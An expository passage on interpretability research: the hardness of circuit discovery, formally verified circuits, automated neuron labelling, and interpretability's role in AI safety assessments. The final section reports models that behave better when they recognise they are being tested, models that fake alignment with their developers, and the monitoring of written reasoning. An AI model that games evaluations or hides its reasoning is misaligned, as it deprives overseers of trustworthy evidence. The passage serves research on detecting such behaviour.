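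Common automated methods go through components one at a time and remove each one if doing so makes little difference. Adolfi and colleagues think these methods are well suited to finding this weaker kind of circuit but not the smallest circuit. This would explain why published circuits often contain unnecessary components and fail on inputs outside the examples used to find them.

A hardness proof shows that some networks are difficult to analyse, and those networks were constructed to be difficult. Trained networks could be easier. School timetabling is also NP-hard in general, but schools still produce timetables. Several of the circuit problems can be translated into a standard logic problem for which very effective software exists. Researchers may also accept a circuit somewhat larger than necessary. Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have a helpful structure, but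 think the evidence so far is against it.

Considering only realistic inputs doesn't automatically make a network's decisions easier to explain. *Hard to Explain* (2024) proves that, for several kinds of explanation, the problem remains just as hard in the worst case. A complete and legible description of a model also doesn't make every question about it easy. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020), by Barceló, Monet and colleagues, compared neural networks with simpler models on several kinds of question. It is easy to find the smallest change to an input that would reverse a decision tree's answer, but NP-hard for a neural network. Yet even for a decision tree, which people can read line by line, it is NP-hard to find the fewest facts about an input that are enough to determine the answer.

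### Circuits that hold for a range of inputs

Researchers can also prove that a circuit is faithful instead of testing it on examples. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) did this for small image-recognition networks in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*. They joined the full network and a copy of the circuit so that both received the same image. They used verification software to prove that the two outputs would never differ by more than a set amount for any change to the image within a small range.

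Their method starts with the whole network and removes a component only if the software can prove that the smaller circuit still agrees. For comparison, they ran the same procedure but tested agreement on sample images instead of proving it. The table shows how often the circuits found by sampling held throughout the range, and how long each method took on average:

| Images | Sampled circuits that held | Time with sampling | Time with proof |
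|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects | 46.5% | 0.23 seconds | 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits | 19.2% | 0.31 seconds | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 27.6% | 0.11 seconds | 17 minutes |
| Views from a taxiing aircraft | 9.5% | 0.01 seconds | 3 minutes |

All the proven circuits held, and they were only slightly larger than the sampled ones, averaging about 19 components instead of 16 for everyday objects. The sampled circuits therefore failed because the search had kept the wrong components or slightly too few, not because faithful circuits had to be huge.

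The guarantees cover only slight changes to particular images, so they don't show how a circuit behaves on a completely different image. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current verification software can't handle state-of-the-art models. But their results cast doubt on circuits that researchers have tested only on samples, including most circuits in language models.

Hadad and colleagues also show why removing components one at a time can miss a smaller circuit. If two components cancel each other out, each appears necessary, although removing both would leave the output correct. They prove that one pass of removals avoids this problem if adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. Some of their stricter tests of faithfulness have this property.

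### What automation changes

Automation could greatly reduce the labour of interpretability, since a model such as Claude 3 Sonnet has far too many features for people to label by hand. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI showed GPT-4 passages of text with a neuron's activity on each token and asked it to describe what the neuron responded to. A model then used only this description to predict the neuron's activity on other text, and the researchers scored the description by how well the predictions matched the actual activity.

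They did this for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. Just over 1,000 descriptions, or about 0.3%, scored at least 0.8 out of 1. Neurons that respond to several unrelated things are especially hard to describe. Researchers have since used similar methods to label the features that sparse autoencoders find. A good score shows that a description predicts when a neuron is active, but not how the neuron affects the output. An automated system can test this effect by ablating the neuron and checking whether the predicted behaviour changes.

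Automation helps much less with searches that grow exponentially. If researchers have to test every subset of a network's neurons, a thousand times as much computing power would let them add only about ten neurons to the search. They would gain more from an AI that found a better way to describe the network, just as writing numbers as powers of the same base turns multiplication into addition.

AI systems could also write proofs. People wouldn't have to trust the system that wrote a formal proof, because a simple program can check every step, but they would still have to make sure that the system proved the right statement. Using AI could make long proofs about networks practical, but it wouldn't remove the noise that Gross and colleagues encountered or supply a formal definition of manipulation.

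Two studies from August 2026 suggest that AI agents do research well when they can measure their progress, but badly when they have to judge which research is worthwhile. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues describe AI agents at Anthropic that tried to reduce ten measurable problems in small open models, including deception and sycophancy. The agents' best methods worked better than ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

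In the other study, *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to choose the better proposal in 92 pairs of ideas for safety research. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Random guessing would match at least 55 of the 92 labels about one time in 25, so even the best model was not far above chance. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with newer models, two scored near chance and one scored below it.

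Interpretability involves both kinds of work. An agent can measure how well a circuit reproduces a model's outputs or how much accuracy a proof guarantees, and it can keep trying until the number improves. It is harder to measure whether a list of features leaves out something important, or whether an explanation that passes every test is still misleading. An agent that optimises only what it can easily measure might produce many explanations like the six-part account of "her", which looked excellent until someone searched for damaging ablations.

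### Interpretability in safety assessments

As of late 2026, nobody can use interpretability to verify that a leading model is safe. Barez and colleagues describe several more limited uses, including monitoring a model's activations, steering its behaviour and editing its stored knowledge. They say it is unclear whether current methods are good enough to deal with important failures that behavioural tests miss, such as a model that only pretends to share its developers' goals.

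Researchers can already use these methods to check whether a behavioural test is misleading. A model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic's researchers found internal representations related to this recognition and suppressed them. Some kinds of misbehaviour became more common, which was evidence that the ordinary test results had been too favourable. The researchers did not need a complete explanation of the model to do this, but they could observe only the effects of the representations they had found.

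Such evidence is more useful for detecting danger than for ruling it out. Finding one representation that makes a model lie is enough to show a problem. If researchers find none, the model may be honest, or they may have used the wrong dictionary of features or tested the wrong situations.

The evaluation organisation METR reviewed part of Anthropic's risk report in October 2026. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models pursuing the wrong goals was low. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Limited ability is a temporary reason for confidence, since developers are working to make models more capable.

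Developers also rely on reading the reasoning that models write out. In its December 2026 report on monitoring, the UK's AI Security Institute found that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and that no other method can yet fully replace monitoring that reasoning. A partial explanation of a model's internal computation could therefore become more valuable, even if it falls far short of a proof. For example, if researchers knew where a model represents the result of a hidden step, and that the model uses this representation, they could check whether its written answer was consistent with that result.
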